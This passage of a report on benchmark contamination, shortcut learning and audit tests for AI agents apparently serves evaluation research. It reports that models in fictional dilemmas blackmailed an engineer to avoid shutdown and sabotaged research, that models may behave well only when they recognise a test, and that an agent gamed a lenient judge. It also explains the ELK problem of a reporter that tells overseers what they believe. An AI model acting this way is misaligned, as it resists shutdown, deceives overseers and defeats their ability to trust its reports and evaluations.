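VSI-Bench is the closest of these to the house in this report's running example. It shows a model videos of indoor scenes and asks how many chairs there are, how big the room is, or in what order objects appeared. Most of its questions come from templates, as do those in CV-Bench, and in both benchmarks some answers are right much more often than others. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". When CV-Bench asks which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never the right answer in the 42 that mention one.

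Some of these patterns are real knowledge. Dishwashers vary little in size, so a model that has learned their usual size can answer a question about the size of the one in the video. But its answer isn't evidence that it looked at that dishwasher.

Comparing VSI-Bench with MMStar, whose designers chose questions that need the image, shows what the method adds to an ordinary blind test. The untrained model scores almost the same on MMStar as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, close to guessing on both. After training, it gains 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar. The model learned almost nothing from the questions in MMMU, a test of academic knowledge, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice ones correctly without the images, apparently mostly from what it already knew.

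The method also gives each question x a bias score, s(x), which is the trained model's score on x when x was held out. If s(x) is high, a model can probably answer the question without looking. Subtracting the untrained model's score on x separates patterns in the test from what the model already knew. Designers can then rewrite the question, vary its answers, remove it, or accept the bias.

The paper's title is deliberately provocative. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that they are proposing an audit for benchmark designers to run before release, "not a recipe for training deployed models on test answers". They train the text model only to find flaws in the questions. Its score of 42.7 on VSI-Bench therefore doesn't measure how well any vision model understands rooms. It also isn't a fair baseline for vision models, because the text model has seen right answers to most of the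 test.

A vision model can learn the same patterns without training on the test itself. The researchers trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that takes video as input, on 10,000 new questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates using different scenes. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 36.7 to 57.1. With the video switched off, its score rose from 25.9 to 44.7, which is higher than the 36.7 it had scored with video before the training.

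Training raised the score with video by 20.4 points and widened the gap between that score and the score without video by 1.6 points. The model's use of the video probably improved by more than 1.6 points. If it learned to count chairs properly in rooms with two chairs, its blind guess of "2" would also be right in those rooms, so the gap would not reflect the improvement. The researchers used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions, mostly ones with predictable answers. On the remaining questions, training raised the score by 17.4 points with video and 11.7 without, so some of the gain needed the video, but a large share did not.

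The filtering seems to have worked. It widened the gap between the trained model's seeing and blind scores from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. An automated version, which repeatedly removes the questions with the highest bias scores and then recalculates the scores of the rest, produced gaps of 14.1 to 14.7 points.

A low score on the stress test is weaker evidence than a high one, because a stronger model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed. A text-only model also can't detect shortcuts in the images. If the key were always in the room with the blue carpet, an agent could learn to look for the carpet, and auditing the questions wouldn't reveal the shortcut.

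### Rules that fit one family of questions

Even when the answers are balanced, an agent can learn a rule that works only for one way of building questions. Researchers have studied this most directly with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or know. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look for it, one has to keep track of where she thinks the marble is as well as where it actually is.

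In *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, Sarangi and Salam (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on three sets of theory-of-mind questions, separately and in every combination. Hi-ToM uses stories that a program assembles from templates, FANToM uses natural-sounding conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM uses stories designed to be difficult. The model earned 1 point for a right answer and 0.1 for using the required format. They also tested it on OpenToM, a fourth set it had not been trained on, and on a different type of question about FANToM's conversations, which asks for a list of everyone who knows a certain fact. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

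| Tested on | Untrained | Trained on Hi-ToM | Trained on FANToM | Trained on ExploreToM | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-ToM | 44.4 | 82.9 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 81.2 |
| FANToM | 27.0 | 18.5 | 91.5 | 14.5 | 92.0 |
| ExploreToM | 57.5 | 56.9 | 54.4 | 85.1 | 81.1 |
| FANToM lists | 43.0 | 45.8 | 40.9 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 59.4 |

Each kind of training produced a large gain on its own questions and almost none on others. The clearest example is the model trained on FANToM, which correctly judged over 90% of the time whether a particular character had a false belief, but was no better than before at listing who knew what in the same kind of conversation. If it had learned to keep a record of each character's beliefs, it should have improved at both types of question.

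The rise from 27.0% to 91.5% may also overstate how much the model learned. FANToM's false-belief questions have two options, so guessing should give about 50%. A score of 27% suggests that the untrained model was biased toward the wrong option, so part of the gain could come from simply learning to pick the other one.

Hi-ToM's questions come in orders. A first-order question asks where Ann thinks the tangerine is, a second-order question where Ann thinks Ben thinks it is, and so on up to four people. The untrained model did worse on the higher orders, as people do, but after training it did better on them than on the lower ones.

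| | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.8 | 48.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| Trained on first-order questions | 75.0 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 27.5 |
| Trained on fourth-order questions | 35.0 | 52.5 | 73.3 | 85.8 |
| Trained on first, second and third | 73.3 | 77.5 | 86.7 | 94.2 |

The model in the last row did best on fourth-order questions, which it had never been trained on. Sarangi and Salam think the model is much more likely to have exploited some regularity in the templates than to have mastered reasoning about nested beliefs. They don't identify the regularity, but the way the stories work suggests one possibility.

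In the simplest version of such a story, five people are in a room with a tangerine. They leave one at a time, and some of them move it before they go. A question might ask where Ann thinks Ben thinks the tangerine is. If Ben left first, Ann saw him go and knows he missed any later moves. If Ann left first, she missed them herself. Either way, the answer is where the tangerine was when the first of the two left. The same holds for a chain of three or four people, so an agent can answer questions of every order by finding out which of the named people left first. This rule works as long as nobody learns about later moves after leaving, but it doesn't help with other kinds of questions, such as whether Ben is pleased.

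A cruder rule is to ignore the names and answer with the tangerine's location when the first person left the room. If each question names different people at random, that person is named in 20% of first-order questions, 40% of second-order, 60% of third-order and 80% of fourth-order ones. The rule is right at least that often, and is also sometimes right by luck when nobody moved the tangerine in between. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scored 35.0%, 52.5%, 73.3% and 85.8%, a little above those figures each time. This is only suggestive, because people return to the room in many of the real stories, which changes the percentages, and nobody has checked whether the model used this rule. But the rule shows how practice on the hardest questions could produce an agent that fails the easiest ones.

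Another experiment did find transfer. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained models from the same family on 3,200 questions, most in the style of Hi-ToM and the rest from ExploreToM. They then tested the models on ToMi, which none of them had been trained on. They also fine-tuned copies of each model on the right answers, without showing or rewarding any reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ToMi.

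| Model size | Untrained | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuned on answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 29.4 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 54.1 | 75.9 | 76.3 |
| 3 billion | 47.8 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| 7 billion | 54.7 | 74.0 | 80.9 |
| 7 billion, long-context version | 54.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |

These are big gains on a set not used in training, and GPT-4o scored only 62.0% on it. Sarangi and Salam trained the same 7-billion-parameter model, so a difference between models can't explain why only one experiment found transfer, but a difference between the tests probably can. A program also generated ToMi's stories, in which people again enter rooms, move an object and leave, so a rule about who left first still works. OpenToM's stories are longer and were written by a language model. Some of its questions also cover things the other sets don't, such as whether a character would think that a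 container had become fuller.

But the model didn't improve even on a familiar type of question when the stories changed. After Sarangi and Salam trained it on Hi-ToM, its score on Hi-ToM's second-order questions rose from 48.3% to 77.5%, while its score on OpenToM's second-order questions about an object's location went from 44% to 42%.

After reinforcement learning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to Hi-ToM were 88.4% shorter, while its accuracy rose from 40.7% to 79.2%. Lu and colleagues call this "reasoning collapse" and conclude that these benchmarks may not require simulating mental states step by step. Short answers don't prove this, since a network can work something out internally without writing it down. But fine-tuning on answers alone did about as well as reinforcement learning, so the model could reach similar scores without being taught to reason in words.

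The larger models kept writing long, useful reasoning. When the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the long-context model's reasoning on fourth-order questions, with the concluding sentence removed, its accuracy rose from 30.5% to 77.3%. Reasoning from the 3-billion-parameter model raised it to only 55.8%. This is the best evidence in either paper that training taught a model to track who believes what, although a written account of who left the room first would also have helped GPT-4o-mini.

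There is less evidence of this kind about space. Brown and colleagues trained their video model on spatial questions by fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, and tested it on the same templates they used in training. The closest thing to a transfer test used Chen and colleagues' Sokoban agent from the previous section, which learned to predict one grid game and got no better at another. All of these models were small, and larger ones may well learn more general rules. As a precaution, the theory-of-mind results suggest using a second test whose stories or buildings come from a different generator, because a model that has learned a narrow rule can still score well on a new set from a similar generator.

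### What the grader believes

So far, the answer key has been right. But when people supply the answers, an agent can also learn to say what those people would believe, even when they are mistaken. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this problem in a thought experiment.

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's cameras will show after any series of actions. A planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to the owners. Some of those actions would let a thief take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, so the footage would look fine. The predictor may still contain the information that the diamond is gone, because predicting the footage requires information about what is in front of the lens.

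To extract this knowledge, the owners add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" It resembles the answering network in Das and colleagues' experiment, but no simulator supplies the correct answers, so the owners have to train it on cases that they judge themselves from the footage. They want the reporter to become a direct translator, which finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words. It could instead become a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the footage would conclude and gives that as its answer.

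Suppose the owners train the reporter on 1,000 cases and judge every one correctly. The direct translator gives the true answer each time, and the human simulator gives the owners' answer, which is the same. Both score 100%, so the training favours neither. Now suppose that photographs fooled the owners in ten cases. The human simulator still scores 100% because it makes the same ten mistakes, while the direct translator drops to 99% for giving the true answers. The training then favours the human simulator.

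The argument depends on three premises. The first is that the predictor has the information and that it can be translated. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a follow-up post, models the predictor and the human as two networks of variables linked by probabilities. Both networks reflect the same reality, so a mapping between them should exist, but nobody knows how to write it down. The human simulator translates only the observations and infers everything else as the human would. The second premise is that some deceptions will fool the owners however hard they look. The third is that training could produce the human simulator at least as easily as the direct translator.

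Most proposed fixes are meant to undermine one of the last two premises. Christiano and colleagues examined these fixes through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails.

- The owners could use AI assistants to help them understand what is happening in the vault. The breaker replies that training may discover ways of understanding the world that human science, even with help and similar computing power, would not reach. Some deceptions would still get through.
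- Training could favour simpler reporters, since a direct translator only has to read off a fact that is already there. But if the predictor represents the world in very unfamiliar terms, translation may be complicated, while the human simulator needs only a model of human reasoning.
- Training could favour faster reporters, because simulating a person's whole train of thought is slow. The answer is similar: translating from an alien enough representation might be slower still.
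- The owners could ask many related questions and penalise contradictions. A careful person's mistaken beliefs can be perfectly consistent, however, and so can a simulation of them.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the thought experiment, later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for new ideas. *Prizes for ELK proposals* set out the rules, under which an entry could win if it survived every existing counterexample and forced the breaker to think of a new one. The center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. One group of entries tried to expose a human simulator by how easily it could be adapted to other jobs, such as predicting how uncertain a person would feel. The center replied in *ELK prize results* that any reporter has a more complicated version, with its workings scrambled, that can't easily be adapted to anything. If simulating a human is much easier than translating,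 a scrambled simulator would still be easier than a translator, so training could still produce it.

As that last reply shows, the breaker only has to describe a possible failure, even if it is hard to see why ordinary training would scramble a reporter. So the argument shows that right answers on the cases people can check don't guarantee honest answers on the others, but not that training usually produces human simulators. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes the same uncertainty in a chatbot: if its trainers never mark a wrong answer as right, training favors neither telling the truth nor telling them what they believe.

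For agents in simulated houses, the problem mostly goes away, because the simulator records where the key is even if a photograph of a key would fool the camera. It returns when a language model grades the answers. As a small example, an agent in VAGEN satisfied its judge by using the same sentence for every board, though it exploited a lenient judge and didn't need a model of what the judge believed. A researcher could also use a simulator to test for the problem more directly, by training a reporter on answers that rely on the camera alone, then asking about rooms where the camera was misleading and comparing the replies with the simulator's record.

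### The look of the test

An agent can also learn how to behave in the kind of situation a test presents without changing much elsewhere. The clearest experiment concerns conduct rather than knowledge of an environment. In an earlier study, Anthropic had placed language models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model discovered that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him, and several models did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's attempts to train this behaviour away.

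They first generated thousands of scenarios structured like the test, in which a model has a goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that rejected the unethical option. Then they tried other kinds of data. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
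|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, model declines | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, model also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

To get the explanations, the researchers gave the model extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules while it wrote its responses, then deleted those instructions before training on the responses. As before, the model declined in every example, but now it usually said why.

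In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The model has no tools and nothing to gain, so its situation is quite unlike the test. Yet training on this data worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data. It also did better on a separate automated audit covering many kinds of misbehaviour, which test-like training hadn't reduced. The same pattern appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

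Test-like training left the developer worse off in one respect, because it removed the visible symptom of the broader problem and the test could no longer detect that problem.

The researchers' own checks suggest that most of the improvement came from the content of the training responses, rather than from how much the training data differed from the test. They produced the advice data in several steps. In the last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, training on the same dilemmas reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. The difference between the training data and the test did make it easier to believe that the improvement was general.

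Training on text that contained no examples of the model's own behaviour also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems acting well, none of them written to address blackmail. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and in others the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. This supports the idea that what a model learns from an example depends on the explanation the model already has for that example.

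"Reasons" here means the explanation the model gives the user. The researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning, so the experiments don't show that the stated reasons caused its choices. The separate audit covers only a finite set of scenarios, and most of the experiments used mid-sized and smaller Claude models. The experiments also don't show that explanations would help an agent learn a floor plan. The equivalent there might be training it to say why a locked door closes off the bedroom.

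A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Sonnet 4 couldn't have recognised the blackmail test from reading about it, because Anthropic published the scenario only after collecting the model's original training data. But newer models recognise tests more often, and according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

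A model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its score only if it changes what the model does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic's own audits of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% in three earlier models. Anthropic published little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made, so readers can't tell how far the audit scores would hold when the model believes its actions are real.

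## Measuring how much of a higher score is only practice

A developer who has trained an agent on a set of questions can check the gain with an audit test, a second test of the same ability that the agent has never practised. Suppose training raises an agent's score on questions about houses from 60% to 90%, while its score on the audit test rises from 60% to 70%. The share of the gain that carried over is

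(70 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 10/30

or one third. The other 20 points appear only on the practised test. They may come from memorised answers or quirks of the questions, but some could be real skill that the audit test doesn't call on.

The fraction is meaningful only if a point on the audit represents as much improvement as a point on the practised test. If three in ten of the audit's questions had faulty answer keys, an agent that answered every question correctly would score about 70%, so the agent in the example would have gained every point it could. Similarly, if half of the audit's questions were about staircases, which the practised test never covered, an agent that improved by 30 points on everything else would gain only 15. The audit also has to stay secret, because an agent that had practised both tests could gain 30 points on each without learning anything about houses.

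Even a well-matched audit needs many questions. If the developer draws 100 new questions each time, the 10-point gain has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true carry-over could be anywhere from zero to three quarters. The developer also needs a comparison agent that had the same training without the questions, to check whether the audit score would have risen anyway.

### Score inflation in schools

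Education researchers developed this method for American schools, where officials reward and punish people according to test results. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, gave students in one large district an unfamiliar test that covered the same content as their usual one. The students appeared to be much weaker in reading and mathematics than their usual scores suggested.

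Texas later provided a much larger comparison. Students there had to pass the state test, TAAS, to finish high school, and the results affected teachers' evaluations and sometimes their pay. The state published the questions every year and wrote new ones that closely resembled them. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) used as its audit the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples students across the country and has no consequences for them or their teachers.

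Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth graders in Texas gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, so about two fifths of the gain carried over. Black and Hispanic students gained up to 0.49 on TAAS, but students of colour gained only 0.15 on NAEP. Scores were also rising nationally, so the NAEP gains weren't all due to the Texas system. Only the white students gained more than the national trend, by 0.08. In fourth-grade mathematics, however, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP, well above the national trend, though their TAAS gains were larger.

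The two tests also showed different trends in the score gap between black and white students, which grew slightly on NAEP but shrank substantially on TAAS. By 1998, the TAAS gap was about half the size of the NAEP gap.

Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Students who did well on TAAS mathematics tended to do well on another mathematics test (correlation 0.46), but schools' average scores on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (0.02). School averages on the non-TAAS tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. One explanation is that schools differed in how hard they drilled for TAAS, although the sample of 20 schools was too small and unrepresentative to confirm this. If AI developers differ as much in how hard they train on a benchmark, its scores could rank one developer's agents quite well but still be a poor way to compare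 developers.

Kentucky teachers credited test preparation and familiarity with the test much more than improved knowledge for their schools' first score gains, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). The Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* notes that the state's scores on the ACT, a college entrance exam, stayed flat through the 1990s.

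The most recent national comparison, *Two Watches* (Reardon, Ho and Min, 2026), found a smaller but persistent gap. It matched 628 two-year changes on state tests with changes on NAEP between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic period. State scores rose by an average of 0.046 standard deviations every two years, while NAEP scores fell by 0.005.

The audit was noisy, because only about half of the variation in states' two-year NAEP changes was real and the rest was sampling error. The typical error in one state's NAEP change was 0.045, nearly as large as the average gap between the tests, so a comparison for a single state could mislead. Estimates that combined the state test with NAEP, after allowing for the gap, had a typical error of 0.028. A practised test can therefore still be informative once an audit has shown how much its scores tend to overstate improvement.

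### The case for teaching to a good test

Defenders of high-stakes testing have replied that the evidence for score inflation is weak. The essay *Source of Lake Wobegon* argues that the evidence comes largely from one experiment in an unnamed district with unnamed tests, and that researchers have been too quick to dismiss cheating by educators as a cause. The first objection applies to the 1991 study but much less to the later comparisons, which used public tests and covered whole states.

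A better reply is that good teaching should produce a gap between two tests. A state that teaches its own curriculum well will gain more on a test of that curriculum than on a national test of something slightly different. Reardon and colleagues accept that the gap they found is consistent with both this explanation and inflation. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, also warn that even meaningful gains usually carry over only partly. They consider the simple comparison useful only when the gap is very large, and recommend working out which skills improved and whether those are the ones people care about.

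If a test covers everything worth learning, preparing students for it is the same as teaching them. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* recalls that when schools tested only simple skills, teachers spent little time on harder ones, which suggests that more demanding tests could lead to more demanding lessons. But Kentucky's system included portfolios of students' writing, as Education Week (1998) reported, and its teachers still attributed the early gains mainly to preparation and familiarity. A richer test may therefore be worth teaching to and still need an audit to check how much of a higher score is only practice.

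This defence may work better for agents than in schools, because a simulator can generate far more questions than any exam board. Audits can also be much more precise for agents than for schoolchildren, because a developer can train two copies of the same model, one with the test questions and one without.

### Planting answers that nobody could work out

Researchers first tried the schools' remedy of writing a new test. GSM8K is a popular public set of school mathematics problems, and in 2024 another team wrote GSM1k, a new set matched to it in style and difficulty. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) reports that some families of language models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, while others scored about the same. Such a drop suggests that a model depended on the old test, but it doesn't show whether the model had seen the answers or had only practised similar problems.

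*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of leaked answers by using tasks whose answers a model could learn only from a leak. It used 2,048 small programming tasks, half of them database queries and half Python functions. In one task, a model might have to list the records whose value is at least some threshold, which could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. The task description includes a code and a note that a private registry assigns one of the four options to that code. Nothing in the task indicates which one, so a model that hasn't seen the registry can only guess.

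Software inserts the model's choice into a program, runs the program on hidden data and checks the output. Before the experiment, Singh ran all four options for every task. A task stayed in the set only if one option gave the right output on all the hidden data and each of the others failed on at least a quarter of it.

For each kind of task, Singh then trained two versions of each model. Version A saw the registry entries for half of the tasks, and version B saw those for the other half. Each entry appeared 64 times, and both versions also trained on the same background material. Every task therefore had one version that knew its answer, or at least had been shown it, and one that hadn't. The exposure effect, meaning the part of a score caused by earlier contact with the test's content, is the average over all N tasks f of the difference between them:

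exposure effect = (1/N) Σ_f [ accuracy on f with exposure − accuracy on f without it ]

Both versions attempt the same task and have had the same amount of training, so the effect can't come from exposed tasks being easier or from extra training.

The table shows accuracy in percent and the gain from exposure in percentage points. Rewording changed only how the task was phrased. Restructuring changed the names of the tables, columns or data fields, which also changed the program.

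| | Unexposed | Exposed | Gain | Gain when reworded | Gain when restructured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, database | 24.83 | 28.05 | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65 | 31.85 | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, database | 25.01 | 35.67 | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98 | 29.24 | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

The 95% confidence intervals for all twelve gains exclude zero. On average, exposure added 6.33 points on the original tasks, 6.28 on the reworded ones and 4.05 on the restructured ones. If a developer used the new versions as audit tests, 99% of the gain would seem to carry over to the reworded tasks and 64% to the restructured ones, even though none of it was programming skill. The code and its correct option were the same in every version, so a model that had memorised the pair could use it in all of them.

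A reworded question therefore still counts as practised. A useful audit question needs a different answer from the original, for example because the researcher has moved the key to another room.

The experiment isolates the effect of leaked facts because skill doesn't help in it, as the scores of about 25% without exposure to those facts confirm. So it can't measure skill gained by practice. An agent that has answered thousands of questions about different houses may have become better at keeping track of doorways, and LeakScale wouldn't detect that.

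Practicing a task can raise a model's test score as much as seeing the test's own examples. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, trained some copies of GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on a test's own examples and others on an equal number of different examples of the same task. The two groups often scored about the same. A developer who compared the first group only with models trained on neither set might have attributed the gain to leaked answers when it came from familiarity with the task.

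Singh's figures also can't be subtracted from other scores as a general correction. On the same database tasks, the effect was more than three times as large for Gemma as for Mistral. Each version was trained only once, with leaked answers added deliberately, so the results don't show how much ordinary web text inflates scores.

### What a reworded question misses

The registry answers were arbitrary, and a model might treat a problem it can solve differently. Opoku and Banahene tested this with real school questions. They took 200 problems from GSM8K and wrote two fresh versions of each, changing the names and sentences but keeping the numbers and the answer. For each problem, they calculated

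D = score on the public version − average score on the two fresh versions

A model that benefits from having seen the exact public wording should have a positive average D, but so should a model that finds the rewrites harder. To separate these two effects, the researchers also wrote private questions and rewrote them in the same way. No model could have seen either version of the private questions, so any gap between the two versions comes from the rewriting.

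Five open models showed no clear advantage on the public wording, either in GSM8K or in 200 science questions from the ARC-Challenge test. The average D ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and every interval included zero. However, the rule the researchers had set for declaring exposure was so strict that, in simulations, it detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% of GSM8K audits and 11% of ARC audits.

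They then deliberately leaked questions by fine-tuning four small models on the public wording of 100 GSM8K problems, mixed with other material. They used another 100 problems as a comparison. The table shows how many percentage points more the models improved on the leaked problems than on the comparison problems. Each figure for a model is an average over four training runs.

| | Leaked wording | Unseen rewording | Visible to the audit |
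|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

The audit compares the two wordings, so it detects only the difference between the first two columns. It missed about 76% of the effect (95% interval: 50% to 113%), and for StableLM it would have indicated an effect in the wrong direction. The gains were specific to the leaked problems, since general progress in arithmetic would have raised the comparison scores too. In one run, though, OLMo lost 34 points on the comparison problems, so much of its apparent gain came from remembering the leaked problems while getting worse at the others.

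The ARC questions were multiple choice, and the fresh versions kept the answer options word for word. After a leak that paired each question with the text of its correct option, StableLM gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the fresh versions, so the audit did not detect the leak. When Opoku and Banahene reworded the options as well, the gain was still 24 points. That result comes from one model, but it suggests that the model had learned more than to look for a particular string of words.

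### How many copies it takes

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. When they reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, the whole gain from this training disappeared, and scores fell to almost zero, the same as for models that had never seen the test.

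The difference may come from the models and the kind of answer required. These models had only 34 million to 344 million parameters and could hardly do competition mathematics. They also had to write out whole solutions, so they may have memorised each problem and its solution as one long string, which they could recall only when given the original opening. Opoku and Banahene's models were several times larger and could already solve many of the problems, which may have helped them recognise a familiar problem in new words. Singh's tasks displayed the same code in every version, which is an even clearer cue. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, so an auditor can't yet assume that a reworded test will expose memorisation, even though it sometimes does.

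With up to 10 copies, the models scored about as badly as with none, but at around 100 their scores jumped to nearly the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues also recorded a more sensitive measure, the models' loss on the correct solutions, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. A single copy was enough to give almost every model a lower loss than the researchers estimated it could reach with unlimited training on clean text. Exposure can therefore change a model without noticeably raising its test score.

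No standard amount of exposure makes a test unusable. Singh's models saw each answer 64 times and still got most of the exposed tasks wrong. In the MATH experiment, further training on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak, and so did raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly exposed models but cut those of heavily exposed ones by a factor of up to 40. One wrong word can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution, especially a long one.

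Loss on the leaked test could get worse while a model was getting better at mathematics. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems made models that had seen more than 10 copies of the test worse at predicting its solutions. But on problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning improved predictions in 14 of 17 conditions. The models were learning something general while forgetting the test, so the training would have looked like a failure if judged only by the original test.

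### Auditing the scorer instead of the agent

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, which scores responses so that training can favour the better ones. They audit the reward model too. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove a limit on what such an audit can establish. Reward models tend to favour irrelevant features such as length, and developers correct these biases one at a time. They often check a correction on a fixed collection of responses, which the paper calls the audit distribution.

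Training then moves the language model toward responses that the corrected reward model likes, and these may be rare in the collection. In the standard form of this training, the best policy for a prompt x gives each response y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp( R(x,y) / β )

Here π_ref is the language model before training, R is the corrected reward, and β controls how closely training keeps the model to its starting point. Suppose, as an invented example, that every response is either a careful right answer or a confident wrong one, that the reward model gives the wrong ones one extra point, and that β is 1. A model that starts with 1% confident wrong answers ends with about 3%, while one that starts with 50% ends with 73%. An audit of the reward model on a fixed collection gives the same result in both cases, because it doesn't involve either language model.

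The theorem makes this general. Lamparth and colleagues construct four starting models that share the same reward model, correction, true quality of responses and audit collection. Any score computed from the collection is the same for all four, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response. After training, the correction succeeds for one starting model. For another, it raises quality but shifts a different bias, such as overconfidence. For the third, it replaces the old bias with a different one without raising quality. For the fourth, it removes something useful and lowers quality.

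They also produced such a trade-off in a real model. Training a 3-billion-parameter model with a penalty on response length cut its average response from 204 tokens to 170 and left its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test unchanged. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had neither effect.

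The proof assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the model gives a single response to each prompt, whereas an agent acts over many steps. It also shows that misleading cases exist but not how common they are. A second theorem gives a sufficient remedy, in which the auditor also examines responses from models trained with the original and corrected rewards, measures their true quality, and tracks other features that training might have shifted. Even then, the audit can rule out substitution only among the features it tracks. The researchers recommend testing with at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all the evidence needed.

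Despite the theorem, a fixed, secret set of questions can still be useful for auditing an agent. If the finished agent answers the questions itself and the answer key is right, the score measures the optimised agent. The risk comes from checking a judge on old answers and then training an agent to score well with that judge. For example, a judge could grade ordinary descriptions accurately and still accept the VAGEN agent's all-purpose sentence about the gift.

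## Giving every model the same practice before the test

An audit test measures how much of a practised score carries over to new questions. A developer who only wants to know which of several models is better can instead give them all the same practice. Suppose one agent scores 80% on questions about simulated houses and another scores 65%, but the first trained on thousands of similar questions and the second on none. The developer could give both agents the same 5,000 practice questions about other houses and test them again. If they now score 83% and 82%, most of the first agent's lead came from its earlier practice.

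Researchers call this method train-before-test. The evidence for it comes from language models that answer written questions, not from agents that act in an environment.

### Newer models against older ones

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on test data, where a model sees the test's own questions, from training on the test task, where developers use what they know about a test to shape a model's training. Some developers add questions and answers to the general text a model learns from, or choose the mixture of text that gives the best benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating, and compare it to training at altitude, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

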